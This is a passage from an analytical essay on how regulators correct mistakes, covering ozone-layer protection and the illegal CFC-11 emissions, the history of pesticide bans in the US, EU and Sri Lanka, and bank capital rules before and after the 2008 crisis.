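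In a later study with another model, Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012) also found that the ozone layer would have collapsed around the middle of the century without the treaty. Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) used the weather of recent years and found that the Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013. Young and colleagues (2021) included the damage that ultraviolet radiation does to plants, which would then absorb less carbon dioxide. Counting both this effect and the warming caused by CFCs, they estimated that the treaty will have prevented about 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

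The simulations' assumed growth rate of 3 percent is modest compared with the 7 percent the NRC considered in 1979. Their more doubtful assumption is that people would have kept increasing production while their sunburn got worse every year. They would almost certainly have stopped well before 2065. The simulations are a better measure of the danger of unlimited use than of the treaty's effect, which also depends on what governments would have done without it.

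Even so, the estimates show how damaging a delay would have been. If governments had waited until 2020 and then banned every CFC, the longest-lived gases would have kept destroying ozone into the twenty-second century. Chipperfield's estimate is the most useful for judging actual policy, because it covers a period short enough that CFC use could plausibly have kept growing throughout it.

### Undeclared emissions of CFC-11

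By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, after 2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings were unlikely to explain a sudden increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

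Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found foam companies in China that admitted using the banned gas CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They compared readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with wind records to work out where the gas had come from. Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production. Between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, back to roughly their level before the increase.

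The violation took about six years to discover, and most of it was corrected in perhaps a year. That is quick compared with the century CFCs can remain in the air, so the lasting damage was small. But scientists discovered the violation by measuring the air, not through the treaty's reporting system, which relies on countries to declare what they produce. They could locate much of the source only because two stations happened to be downwind, and they could not say where the rest of the increase came from.

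Governments have been slow to fill such gaps. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at the November 2026 meeting, members discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would operate them or on measures against illegal trade. The air also contains more HFC-23, another potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions account for, and members responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the long-term recovery. Because the recovery is slow, measurements must continue for decades, and they are hard to fund once people think the problem has gone away.

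### How far the ozone layer has recovered

By the Secretariat's count, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

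The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single season is a poor guide to recovery. In 2025 the hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reported that the greatest shortfall of ozone that season was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The next year's hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September 2026, about 90 percent of the record set in 2000.

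The weather explains most of the difference. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, which kept a larger area cold enough for the ozone-destroying clouds. Newman, who led the first world-avoided study, estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The hole has also appeared later in the season in recent years, which he takes as a sign of healing. A government that judged the treaty by comparing 2025 with 2026 would have concluded that the treaty had stopped working.

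The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer findings that space debris and feedstock emissions could delay recovery by up to ten years, into the 2070s.

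Feedstocks are ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as raw materials for other products. The treaty exempts them because governments reasonably assumed in 1987 that factories would consume nearly all of them. The 2022 assessment had already found more escaping than expected, and the assumption now needs correcting. Full recovery over Antarctica will come more than ninety years after Molina and Rowland's paper on any of these dates.

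### Favourable conditions and luck

CFCs were easier to control than most global hazards, partly because a small number of chemical companies made them, so governments knew whom to regulate. Those companies could also profit from selling the replacements. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, but said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market. Because work on substitutes depended partly on companies expecting regulation, governments that wait for a substitute before they regulate may wait a long time.

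The economics were also unusually favourable. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett discusses EPA estimates that carrying out the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and yield benefits of well over $1 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. If those figures were anywhere near right, the United States had good reason to act whatever other countries did, so the commons problem was milder than Morone and Woodhouse had feared. Countries have rarely had so clear an economic case for climate policy.

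The harm was also easy to recognise once it appeared. Most people understood skin cancer, and satellite pictures made the hole look like damage. Luckily, ozone fell furthest above a continent with almost no permanent inhabitants, so everyone else had a dramatic warning before losing comparable protection. If the same chemistry had worked best over warm, populated regions, the first clear signal would itself have been a disaster.

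Paul Crutzen, the Dutch chemist who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland in 1995, argued in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s. Scientists would probably not yet have known enough to identify the cause. He concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky". Chlorine spends most of its time in the stratosphere in harmless compounds, but bromine doesn't stay in such compounds for long, and Crutzen put its power to destroy ozone at about a hundred times that of chlorine, atom for atom.

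The 1974 warning grew partly out of a dispute over supersonic airliners. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that exhaust from 500 of them might destroy up to half of the ozone layer. Congress stopped funding the American aircraft that year, mainly because of its cost and noise, but the dispute had drawn scientists into studying what could damage ozone. Morone and Woodhouse regard this loose network of researchers as an early warning system that nobody designed. It worked for CFCs, but only after people had been releasing them for four decades, which would have been too late if they had been releasing Crutzen's bromine compounds instead.

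The outcome is weaker evidence for trial and error than the Montreal Protocol's reputation suggests, because people chose chlorine over bromine without comparing the risks. The precautions that advocates of foresight recommend would not obviously have helped in the 1930s either, since nobody knew then that the chemicals' effect on ozone was worth testing.

### How much was muddling and how much was design

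American policy from 1978 to 1985 was close to Lindblom's method. The EPA took the cheapest available step, studied the results and looked for another that its opponents would tolerate. This gained valuable time, but the agency had no rule for what to do when CFC sales rose again, and it abandoned the production cap.

Governments also strengthened the Montreal Protocol incrementally, agreeing to halve CFCs before they agreed to eliminate them, but they did not adjust each step after seeing its effect on the ozone layer. They had made all the main decisions by 1992, and chlorine over Antarctica did not peak until about 2000. Between meetings, they learned why the ozone hole had formed, how much ozone was disappearing elsewhere and how cheaply companies could do without CFCs. They could tighten the treaty quickly because this evidence arrived decades before the results of the policy.

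The response to ozone depletion fits intelligent trial and error better than either of its rivals. The negotiators managed without an accurate forecast. They began with a partial limit and arranged in advance for expert reviews, for members to tighten the limit without starting again, and for penalties on countries outside the agreement. The weakness was timing, since the first global limits came thirteen years after the warning. Morone and Woodhouse thought greater initial caution might have been justified, given how long any error would take to correct.

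Good procedures also achieved much less where the favourable conditions were missing. By the late 1970s scientists knew that nitrogen fertiliser could damage the ozone layer, because soil microbes turn some of it into nitrous oxide. One early estimate put the possible loss of ozone at about 10 percent. Ravishankara, Daniel and Portmann (2009) calculated that current emissions of nitrous oxide had become more damaging to the ozone layer than those of any other gas. The treaty's members could add nitrous oxide by amendment, as they did HFCs, but they have not. Farmers use nitrogen fertiliser to grow much of the world's food, and no substitute is ready for sale.

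## Pesticide regulation

When governments restricted one pesticide, manufacturers usually had another ready to sell, and the new one often did harm of its own. Over about 150 years, farmers have moved from arsenic compounds to DDT and its chemical relatives, then to organophosphates and then to neonicotinoids, correcting some mistakes and introducing others with each move.

### From arsenic to neonicotinoids

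American farmers began using arsenic insecticides in the 1860s and 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Orchard owners doubted this at first, but they needed bees to pollinate their trees. As Morone and Woodhouse recount, entomologists put netting around a tree with its bees inside, sprayed it as usual and found that a large share of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom had fallen, and orchard owners quickly took the advice.

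Residues on fruit took longer to deal with, because the people who ate the arsenic were not the people who sprayed it. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears from the western states, some with more than twenty times the residue accepted in world trade. Federal officials spent a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. In 1925 a British family fell ill from arsenic on imported American apples. British newspapers printed nearly a thousand articles, cartoons and editorials about contaminated fruit, and the British government threatened to ban American produce. American shippers cleaned up their exports, but fruit sold at home improved more slowly because the farm lobby in Congress kept American limits looser than British ones.

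Some of the damage lasted. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards held more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and growers struggled to keep young trees alive in it. In parts of the Mississippi Valley, arsenic from old spraying was still reducing rice harvests in the 1980s.

DDT replaced arsenic in the mid-1940s. It was cheap, lasted for months and seemed almost harmless to people. But houseflies in Sweden were resistant to it by 1946, two years after it arrived there, and by the mid-1970s more than three hundred pest species had become resistant to at least one pesticide. Spraying kills the susceptible insects and leaves the resistant ones to breed, so farmers made the problem worse when they responded by spraying more often. Once scientists understood this, they began to look for chemicals that break down faster.

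The damage to wildlife was harder to see. DDT builds up in fat, so its concentration rises as one animal eats another. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson documented hundreds of incidents in which DDT and similar insecticides had killed fish and other aquatic animals. The largest incidents each killed more than a million fish. Five years later, the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe compared old egg collections with recent ones and found that peregrine falcons' eggshells had become thinner since the late 1940s, which helped explain why so many eggs broke in the nest. The EPA banned most American uses of DDT in 1972. The 48 contiguous states had about 400 nesting pairs of bald eagles in 1963 and nearly 10,000 by 2007, though protection from hunters also contributed to the increase.

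Many farmers turned to organophosphates, which block an enzyme that nerves need to work normally. These chemicals break down much faster than DDT, but many are far more poisonous to the people who handle them. That kind of harm appears quickly. In 1974 the EPA approved an organophosphate called leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the Texas plant that made it developed severe nervous disorders, the press reported their illness, and the EPA soon withdrew its approval.

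Neonicotinoids, which reached the market in 1991, act much more strongly on insects' nerves than on people's, so farm workers can handle them more safely. Manufacturers often apply them as a coating on seeds, and the growing plant carries the insecticide into its leaves, pollen and nectar. Orchard owners had learned in the 1890s to protect bees by keeping poison off the blossom, but insecticide from coated seeds ends up inside it. French beekeepers blamed treated sunflowers for heavy losses in the mid-1990s, and France suspended the treatment of sunflower seeds in 1999. The European Union (EU) restricted three neonicotinoids in 2013 and banned their outdoor use in 2018.

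Regulators' standard tests used honeybees, which turned out to be a poor guide to other species. Maj Rundlöf and colleagues (2015) compared Swedish fields of oilseed rape grown from seed with and without an insecticide coating. They found fewer wild bees and slower bumblebee colony growth in the treated fields, but no clear effect on honeybee colonies.

### How well trial and error worked

The time people took to correct these harms varied greatly.

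| Harm | Approximate time before an effective response |
|---|---|
| Arsenic killing bees | 20 years, until experts changed their spraying advice |
| Arsenic on exported American fruit | 40 years after the first warning of chronic poisoning, in 1887 |
| DDT killing wildlife | 27 years from public sale to the American ban |
| Leptophos poisoning factory workers | A few years at most |
| Neonicotinoids harming bees | 22 years until the first EU-wide restrictions |

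By the mid-1980s Morone and Woodhouse concluded that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had thought possible, and that long delays had slowed the learning but not prevented it. In 1970 Americans' food contained amounts of DDT and similar pesticides uncomfortably close to the official limit. In the 1980s the expected daily intake of malathion, a common organophosphate, was less than 1 percent of its limit.

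Morone and Woodhouse were careful not to generalise too far from pesticides. Pesticides contain only about 600 chemicals, and fewer than 200 of those account for most use, so regulators can watch them much more closely than all the chemicals in commerce. They also thought the harm from pesticides had been substantial and perhaps partly irreversible.

Their figures for malathion are reassuring only if the official limit is right. Scientists have since found signs of harm from pesticides at doses too low to cause visible illness. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) describes several decades of research linking low-level exposure to pesticides and other chemicals with problems in brain development. In New York, Virginia Rauh and colleagues (2011) measured chlorpyrifos, another organophosphate, in newborns' umbilical cord blood and tested 265 of the children at age seven.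 Children with higher exposure before birth had lower IQ scores and poorer working memory on average.

Parents can't notice a loss like this, because they don't know how their child would have done otherwise. Suppose that a pesticide lowers IQ by 2 points. Scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a study that aims for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 percent test, needs about

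2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 2² ≈ 880

children in each group, even if the exposed and unexposed children are otherwise alike. They rarely are, and researchers also have to wait years for the children to grow old enough to test.

Morone and Woodhouse were right that wildlife and food had become less contaminated with long-lasting poisons. But they were too quick to infer that organophosphates were much less dangerous because they were less persistent. A chemical that disappears within weeks can still do lasting harm if exposure occurs during pregnancy.

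### Why replacements repeat the mistake

When regulators restrict a pesticide, its maker wants another that kills the same insects on the same crops, so the company's chemists often start with a close chemical relative. Similar molecules tend to affect the body in similar ways. But where regulators restrict substances one at a time, they wait for new evidence of harm before restricting the relative. If they take 25 years to restrict each of four relatives in turn, people will live with the same kind of harm for a century, even though the regulators correct every error they find.

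After the EU restricted neonicotinoids, farmers could still use sulfoxaflor outdoors, which acts on the same receptor in insects' nerves. In 2022 the EU confined sulfoxaflor to greenhouses to protect bees.

An unrelated chemical avoids this trap but may do harm that nobody is looking for. DDT seemed less poisonous to people than arsenic, organophosphates broke down faster than DDT, and neonicotinoids were safer for farm workers than organophosphates. Each replacement reduced the problem that worried people at the time but gave little assurance about any other.

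Regulators could deal with a whole family of chemicals at once, but families are hard to define. An American committee that chose industrial chemicals for priority testing tried this in its early years. One of its families, the benzidine-based dyes, included some 500 dyes sold under 25,000 trade names, too varied to test as a group. According to Morone and Woodhouse, the committee mostly went back to recommending individual chemicals. For pesticides, Congress partly solved this problem in 1996 by requiring the EPA to add up people's exposure to all the pesticides that cause harm in the same way. The EPA can therefore restrict an organophosphate that would be safe alone but adds too much to the total.

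### Who has to prove what

The first American pesticide law, passed in 1910, let officials seize a bad product only after it was on sale, and they then had to prove their case in court. A 1947 law made manufacturers register pesticides and submit toxicity tests before selling them. Since 1972 the EPA has been able to refuse registration unless the evidence clearly shows that a pesticide's benefits outweigh its risks. A 1996 law set a stricter standard for residues on food, requiring a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

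EU law also makes the manufacturer show that a pesticide is safe. But American regulators weigh benefits against risks in most decisions other than those about residues on food, whereas the EU's 2009 regulation rules out some hazardous chemicals almost regardless of benefit. For instance, it excludes chemicals known or presumed to cause cancer in people unless exposure is negligible.

The other difference is what happens when nobody reaches a decision. EU approvals expire, the first usually after ten years, and the manufacturer has to apply again with up-to-date evidence. An American registration continues until the EPA changes or cancels it. The EPA is supposed to review each pesticide every fifteen years, but the product stays on sale during the review.

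The EU's first big pesticide review, which began in the 1990s, covered about 1,000 active ingredients on the European market, and only about a quarter stayed. Roughly two-thirds left the market because companies withdrew them or never submitted a complete case, while only about 7 percent failed a full review. Europe probably lost some harmless products this way, since a company may abandon a safe chemical that earns too little to pay for the tests. Farmers left with fewer pesticides also use each one more heavily, which speeds up resistance.

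The contrast is weaker in practice. The EU often extends approvals when its reviews run late. Several governments also used emergency permits to allow banned neonicotinoids on sugar beet seed, until the EU's highest court ruled against this in 2023.

### The chlorpyrifos dispute

Chlorpyrifos became one of the most widely used organophosphates in the United States. The dispute over it concerns "tolerances", the legal limits for residues on food. Nobody may sell food containing a pesticide that has no tolerance, so revoking a pesticide's tolerances effectively ends its use on food crops. The Center for Agricultural and Shale Law has compiled a chronology of the dispute.

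| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2007 | Two environmental groups ask the EPA to end all uses |
| August 2015 | A federal appeals court calls the EPA's delay "egregious" and sets a deadline |
| November 2015 | The EPA proposes to revoke all tolerances |
| March 2017 | The EPA rejects the groups' petition |
| April 2021 | The same court orders the EPA to revoke the tolerances or change them to safe levels |
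| August 2021 | The EPA revokes them all, with effect from February 2022 |
| November 2023 | A different appeals court overturns the revocation |
| December 2024 | The EPA proposes to keep tolerances for 11 crops only |

Growers and a manufacturer brought the 2023 case. More than 80 farm groups had complained that the EPA was ignoring uses its own staff considered safe, and in 2020 the agency had identified 11 crops on which farmers might continue to use chlorpyrifos. Those crops accounted for about 55 percent of the chemical's agricultural use between 2014 and 2018. The EPA's proposal includes limits on where farmers may spray, and the agency expects it to reduce total use by about 70 percent.

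*Chlorpyrifos Parkinson’s Lawsuit Puts Pesticide Exposure Back in Spotlight* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the EPA was still reviewing chlorpyrifos and that farmers could still use it on the 11 crops, including apples, soybeans and wheat. California, Hawaii, New York, Maryland and Oregon have prohibited it, according to the EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Chlorpyrifos*.

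Apart from a gap of about two years, American farmers have been free to use chlorpyrifos on food crops since the 2007 petition. The EU instead treated uncertainty as a reason to end the pesticide's approval. Its food safety agency concluded in August 2019 that it could not set a safe level of exposure, and the EU refused to renew the approval in January 2020.

Countries have also agreed to phase out chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. The decision takes effect on 16 December 2026 for members that have not opted out, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025). The United States never ratified the treaty. The decision still allows many uses, including against locusts, cattle ticks and the pests of many crops. According to *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025), an account by the campaign group Pesticide Action & Agroecology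 Network, the treaty's expert committee had recommended seven exemptions, and governments raised the number to 22 without asking the experts to review the additions.

Meanwhile, Parkinson's disease has emerged as another possible harm of chlorpyrifos. Martin describes Californian research in which people with the highest estimated long-term exposure were more than 2.5 times as likely to develop the disease as people without that exposure. This association does not prove that chlorpyrifos was the cause. A man who lived beside plant nurseries for years is now suing its manufacturers, and lawsuits like his can bring out evidence that regulators missed. Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Approves Two More ‘Forever Chemical’ Pesticides* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court limited people's ability to sue pesticide companies, so such lawsuits may become rarer.

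### Sri Lanka's stepwise bans

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, 47 per 100,000 people a year, and pesticides were involved in about 80 percent of the deaths. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide. The government could therefore save lives by removing the most lethal pesticides from farms, even if it could not address the causes of people's distress.

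The country's pesticide registrar banned pesticides in stages, and at first farmers replaced some of them with another deadly one. After the government banned two organophosphates in 1995, they switched to endosulfan, a relative of DDT. Darren Roberts and colleagues (2003) found that endosulfan killed one patient at a rural hospital in 1994 and 50 in 1998. The government banned endosulfan in 1998, and deaths from it fell sharply.

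By the 2000s three other pesticides, paraquat, dimethoate and fenthion, accounted for about three-quarters of the fatal pesticide poisonings in a large hospital study. From 2008 the government cut their import quotas by a third each year until imports stopped.

*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) used police records to estimate the effect. It projected the 2001 to 2010 trend in suicides forward and compared it with what happened from 2011 to 2015, when the rate of suicide by pesticide fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000. The 2015 rate was 49 percent of the projected rate, or 937 fewer deaths.

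Some people used other methods instead. The paper's table puts suicides by other methods at 23 percent above the trend in 2015, but its text gives 43 percent. Suicides by all methods were still 14 percent below the trend, or about 495 fewer deaths. The comparison has no control group, so something else could have caused part of the fall. Knipe and colleagues considered unemployment and better health care, and argued that neither would have produced such an abrupt change.

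In *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024) used hospital records to follow 79,780 patients at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. They looked for a sudden change between the periods before and after Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, leaving out the years when the bans were coming into force. The share of patients poisoned by pesticides who died fell from 10.9 to 3.9 percent. After allowing for earlier trends, they estimated that the bans were associated with a 67 percent fall in the death rate among these patients.

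By 2015 the government had also restricted four much less lethal pesticides, including chlorpyrifos, for reasons unrelated to suicide. In the same study, pesticide poisonings did not become less common after these restrictions, and the death rate among pesticide patients rose, though it stayed well below its original level. People may have swallowed more dangerous products instead. These findings are less certain because fewer hospitals were taking part by then, but they suggest that a ban meant to prevent one harm can worsen another, and that regulators need to know what farmers will buy next.

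Farmers seem to have lost little from the bans. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) found no drop in farm productivity after the bans of the 1990s, and Knipe and colleagues report that rice yields rose over the period they studied. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that Sri Lanka has cut its suicide rate by 70 percent since 1995, mainly by regulating pesticides, and saved 93,000 lives.

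### The sudden ban of 2021

Gotabaya Rajapaksa campaigned for president in 2019 on a promise to move Sri Lanka to organic farming over ten years. In spring 2021 his government instead stopped imports of all synthetic fertilisers and pesticides almost at once. It wanted to protect farmers' health and was running short of foreign currency.

Farmers had little to use in place of the banned chemicals. The country could not produce nearly enough organic fertiliser, and officials turned away a shipload from China after reporting harmful bacteria in samples. The government exempted tea growers in October and lifted most of the ban in late November, about seven months after announcing it. By then, farmers had already started planting the main rice crop, and the harvest in early 2022 was more than a third smaller than the year before. Tea production fell by about 16 percent in 2022.

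The ban caused only part of this. World fertiliser prices had risen steeply, and by 2022 the country could hardly pay for imports of any kind. The lack of fertiliser probably hurt harvests more than the lack of pesticides did. Nobody can separate these effects well, which is the problem Popper saw in changing everything at once. The government could have tried organic methods in a few districts first and seen the results after one rice crop, which takes about four months to grow.

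Each of the earlier bans ended the use of a product completely, but they were small steps because the registrar removed three pesticides out of more than two hundred, had hospital records showing which ones to choose, and left farmers with alternatives. The 2021 ban was easy to repeal, but the repeal could not recover the harvest already lost.

### Many small errors and one large one

Pesticides suit stepwise correction because there are many of them and each does limited harm. Regulators can withdraw one and leave farmers with others. Countries can learn from each other's mistakes, and what people learn from one dangerous substance helps them recognise related ones. But most of this learning came from injury. Sri Lanka's registrar banned endosulfan because it had killed people, and the ban still came in time to protect others.

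In the early 1970s American companies introduced about 1,000 new chemical compounds a year, and an EPA official later estimated that 10 to 20 percent of such compounds were hazardous to the environment. The country could survive up to 200 new hazards a year because none of them threatened everybody at once.

Suppose, though, that one new compound in 10,000 could do unrecoverable harm to everyone. At 1,000 compounds a year, the chance of releasing at least one of these within ten years would be

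1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Even if regulators corrected every mistake they made with the other compounds, the chance would still be 63 percent, unless they had learned from those mistakes to recognise the fatal compound before its release.

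## Financial regulation

Banking regulators have had more practice at correcting mistakes than most. The economists Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia counted 151 systemic banking crises around the world between 1970 and 2017. Regulators also have plenty of information, since banks publish accounts several times a year and investors reprice their shares every working day. Banking seems to offer the bearable errors and prompt feedback that Morone and Woodhouse asked for, but seventy-five years of corrections did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis, the worst since the 1930s.

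### How capital protects a bank

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Suppose two banks each hold $100 million in loans and other assets, and those assets lose 5 percent of their value.

| | Bank with 4% capital | Bank with 10% capital |
|---|---|---|
| Assets at first | $100 million | $100 million |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | $96 million | $90 million |
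| Capital at first | $4 million | $10 million |
| Assets after the loss | $95 million | $95 million |
| Capital after the loss | −$1 million | $5 million |

The bank with 4 percent capital is insolvent, because it owes more than it has. The other has lost half its capital but can still pay everyone.

Owners often prefer to put in less of their own money. If the assets earn $1 million in a good year, the owners make 25 percent on their money at the first bank and 10 percent at the second. In a bad year, depositors, lenders or taxpayers bear part of the loss. Governments therefore set a minimum capital requirement. The simplest kind, a leverage ratio, compares capital with total assets. A risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value, so a bank needs less capital to hold them.

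### Revisions from 1933 to 2004

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, many of them after runs, in which depositors rushed to withdraw their money before it was gone. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 created federal deposit insurance, which gave most depositors no reason to run, and separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities. About 4,000 banks failed in 1933, but fewer than 100 failed each year after that until the early 1980s.

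In 1988 regulators from the main industrial countries agreed on Basel I, the first international minimum for bank capital. It required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, with each asset counted at one of five weights according to its risk. A loan to a company counted in full and most mortgages counted at half their value, so a bank with $100 million in such mortgages needed only $4 million of capital, like the weaker bank in the table.

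Because all company loans had the same weight, a bank could lend to riskier companies at higher interest without adding capital. A 2013 central bank speech published by the BIS, an organisation owned by central banks, explains that regulators also worried about banks moving risk into assets with lower weights. They tried to correct this in Basel II, agreed in 2004, by letting large banks calculate the weights with their own models.

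*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, describes what followed. The number of calculations a large bank needed rose from single figures to several million. Banks typically based their models of loan losses on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis, and their models of market losses on less than five years. Regulators had also made the models produce lower requirements, to encourage banks to adopt them.

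The Cato Institute's *Two Cheers for the Leverage Ratio* reproduces a chart by Haldane covering a sample of international banks. Their average risk weight fell from just over 70 percent in 1994 to about 40 percent in 2011, so by the official measure they were moving into safer assets. But before the crisis, their assets rose from about 20 times their capital to well over 30 times, which meant that the loss that would wipe out their capital shrank from about 5 percent of assets to about 3 percent.

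### How correction failed before 2008

The American economist Hyman Minsky had argued for decades that long periods of calm make finance fragile. He sorted borrowers by how they expect to repay. A cautious borrower can pay off the loan out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to keep replacing the old loan with a new one. A Ponzi borrower, in Minsky's term, can't even cover the interest and depends on the asset's price rising.

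While house prices are rising, all of these borrowers can usually pay on time. Lenders look at their records, conclude that they have been too strict and lend to weaker borrowers, whose purchases push prices up further. The records are accurate, but they come from a period when even bad loans did well. No federally insured American bank failed between June 2004 and February 2007, the longest such stretch since deposit insurance began, and the crisis started about six months after that stretch ended.

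Meanwhile, much of the lending had moved outside the rules. Banks set up separate companies to buy mortgages and other loans, and these companies borrowed the money from investors for a few weeks or months at a time. A bank often promised to lend to its company if investors stopped doing so. Basel I required no capital against promises that lasted less than a year, so banks wrote them for 364 days. When investors stopped lending in 2007, banks had to honour the promises with little or no capital behind them. The insurance group AIG, which was not subject to bank capital rules, had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage securities against default.

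Krugman's *What Have We Learned From The Crisis?* (2016) dates the start of the crisis to summer 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from some of its funds. He calls this the modern equivalent of a bank shutting its doors. Congress had largely stopped runs by ordinary depositors in 1933, but the investors who lent to these new institutions had no insurance and ran for the same reasons as depositors once had.

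Regulators also checked each bank separately and paid too little attention to what would happen if all of them got into trouble together. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, and wants to keep its capital at 5 percent of assets. Its assets lose 1 percent of their value, which leaves assets of 99 and capital of 4. To get back to 5 percent, it has to shrink its assets to

4 ÷ 0.05 = 80,

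so it sells 19. A single bank can do this safely. If every bank tries to sell a fifth of its assets in the same month, prices collapse and all of them lose more capital, including those that never made a bad loan. An examiner who visited any one of these banks would have approved of its decision to sell.

In her 2014 article *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Roberta Romano argues that Basel's low risk weights for mortgages and mortgage securities encouraged banks around the world to hold the same assets. When those assets lost value, a problem with American mortgages became a global one. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice depends on the opposite condition, that one part can fail without bringing down the rest.

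### The rescue and what it cost

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. A large money market fund, which many people treated as a savings account, held some of Lehman's debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors began pulling their money out of similar funds, which supplied companies with short-term loans. Within days, the US Treasury guaranteed the whole industry.

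Officials improvised much of what they did next. Their method resembled the one Lindblom described, but they had less time than his officials usually did. The House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue plan on 29 September, and Congress passed a revised version four days later. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks it decided to put capital directly into banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, lent to firms that had never been able to borrow from it, supplied dollars to foreign central banks and cut interest rates almost to zero. In early 2009 officials estimated how 19 of the largest American banks would fare in a deeper recession and published the results. Ten of the banks needed more capital, $75 billion in all.

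Most banks repaid the money they received under the $700 billion programme, so the Congressional Budget Office eventually put its net cost at only about $31 billion. The recession cost far more. In 2013 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the United States had lost between $6 trillion and $14 trillion of output, or 40 to 90 percent of what it produces in a year. The range is wide because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown otherwise. Krugman judged in 2016 that the world economy had never fully recovered.

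The rescue worked because the crisis had not disabled the US government or the Federal Reserve. Investors who no longer trusted banks were eager to lend to the government, and the Fed could create as many dollars as it needed. Ireland had neither advantage. In September 2008, its government guaranteed the debts of its main banks, which were more than twice the country's annual output. By late 2010, the government could no longer borrow on affordable terms and needed loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. Ireland recovered because outside lenders could help it, but a disaster that crippled every government at once would leave no one able to do so.

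### Simple rules and complex ones

Governments responded by agreeing to Basel III in 2010. It raised the minimum of common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 7 percent, including a buffer that banks may use in bad times. It also added an international leverage ratio. Haldane and Madouros counted 616 pages in Basel III, compared with 30 in Basel I. They doubted that so much detail would help, and tested whether the complex measures of capital had predicted which banks would fail.

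| | About 100 large international banks | About 8,500 US banks, mostly small |
|---|---|---|
| **Failures** | 37, including banks that needed government help | 442 |
| **Risk-weighted ratio before the crisis** | No significant difference between failed and surviving banks | Lower at banks that failed |
| **Leverage ratio before the crisis** | Lower at banks that failed, by 1.2 percentage points on average | Not a significant predictor |

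The complex measure therefore did worst at the banks for which regulators had designed it. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the opposite result in the United States. One is that the risks at small banks may be simple enough to model well. Another is that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have led some to choose riskier assets, and a risk-weighted ratio would reflect the added risk.

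They also tried to predict failures among American banks from a standard set of indicators covering capital, bad loans, management, earnings and liquid assets. They fitted the model to a random sample of banks, used it to predict which of 4,279 others would fail, and repeated this 10,000 times. With samples of 100 banks, the full model did worse than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single indicator, the share of a bank's assets in cash, government bonds and deposits at other banks. A complicated model fitted to few examples fits coincidences as if they were real patterns. Large banks fail so rarely that their regulators usually face the same problem.

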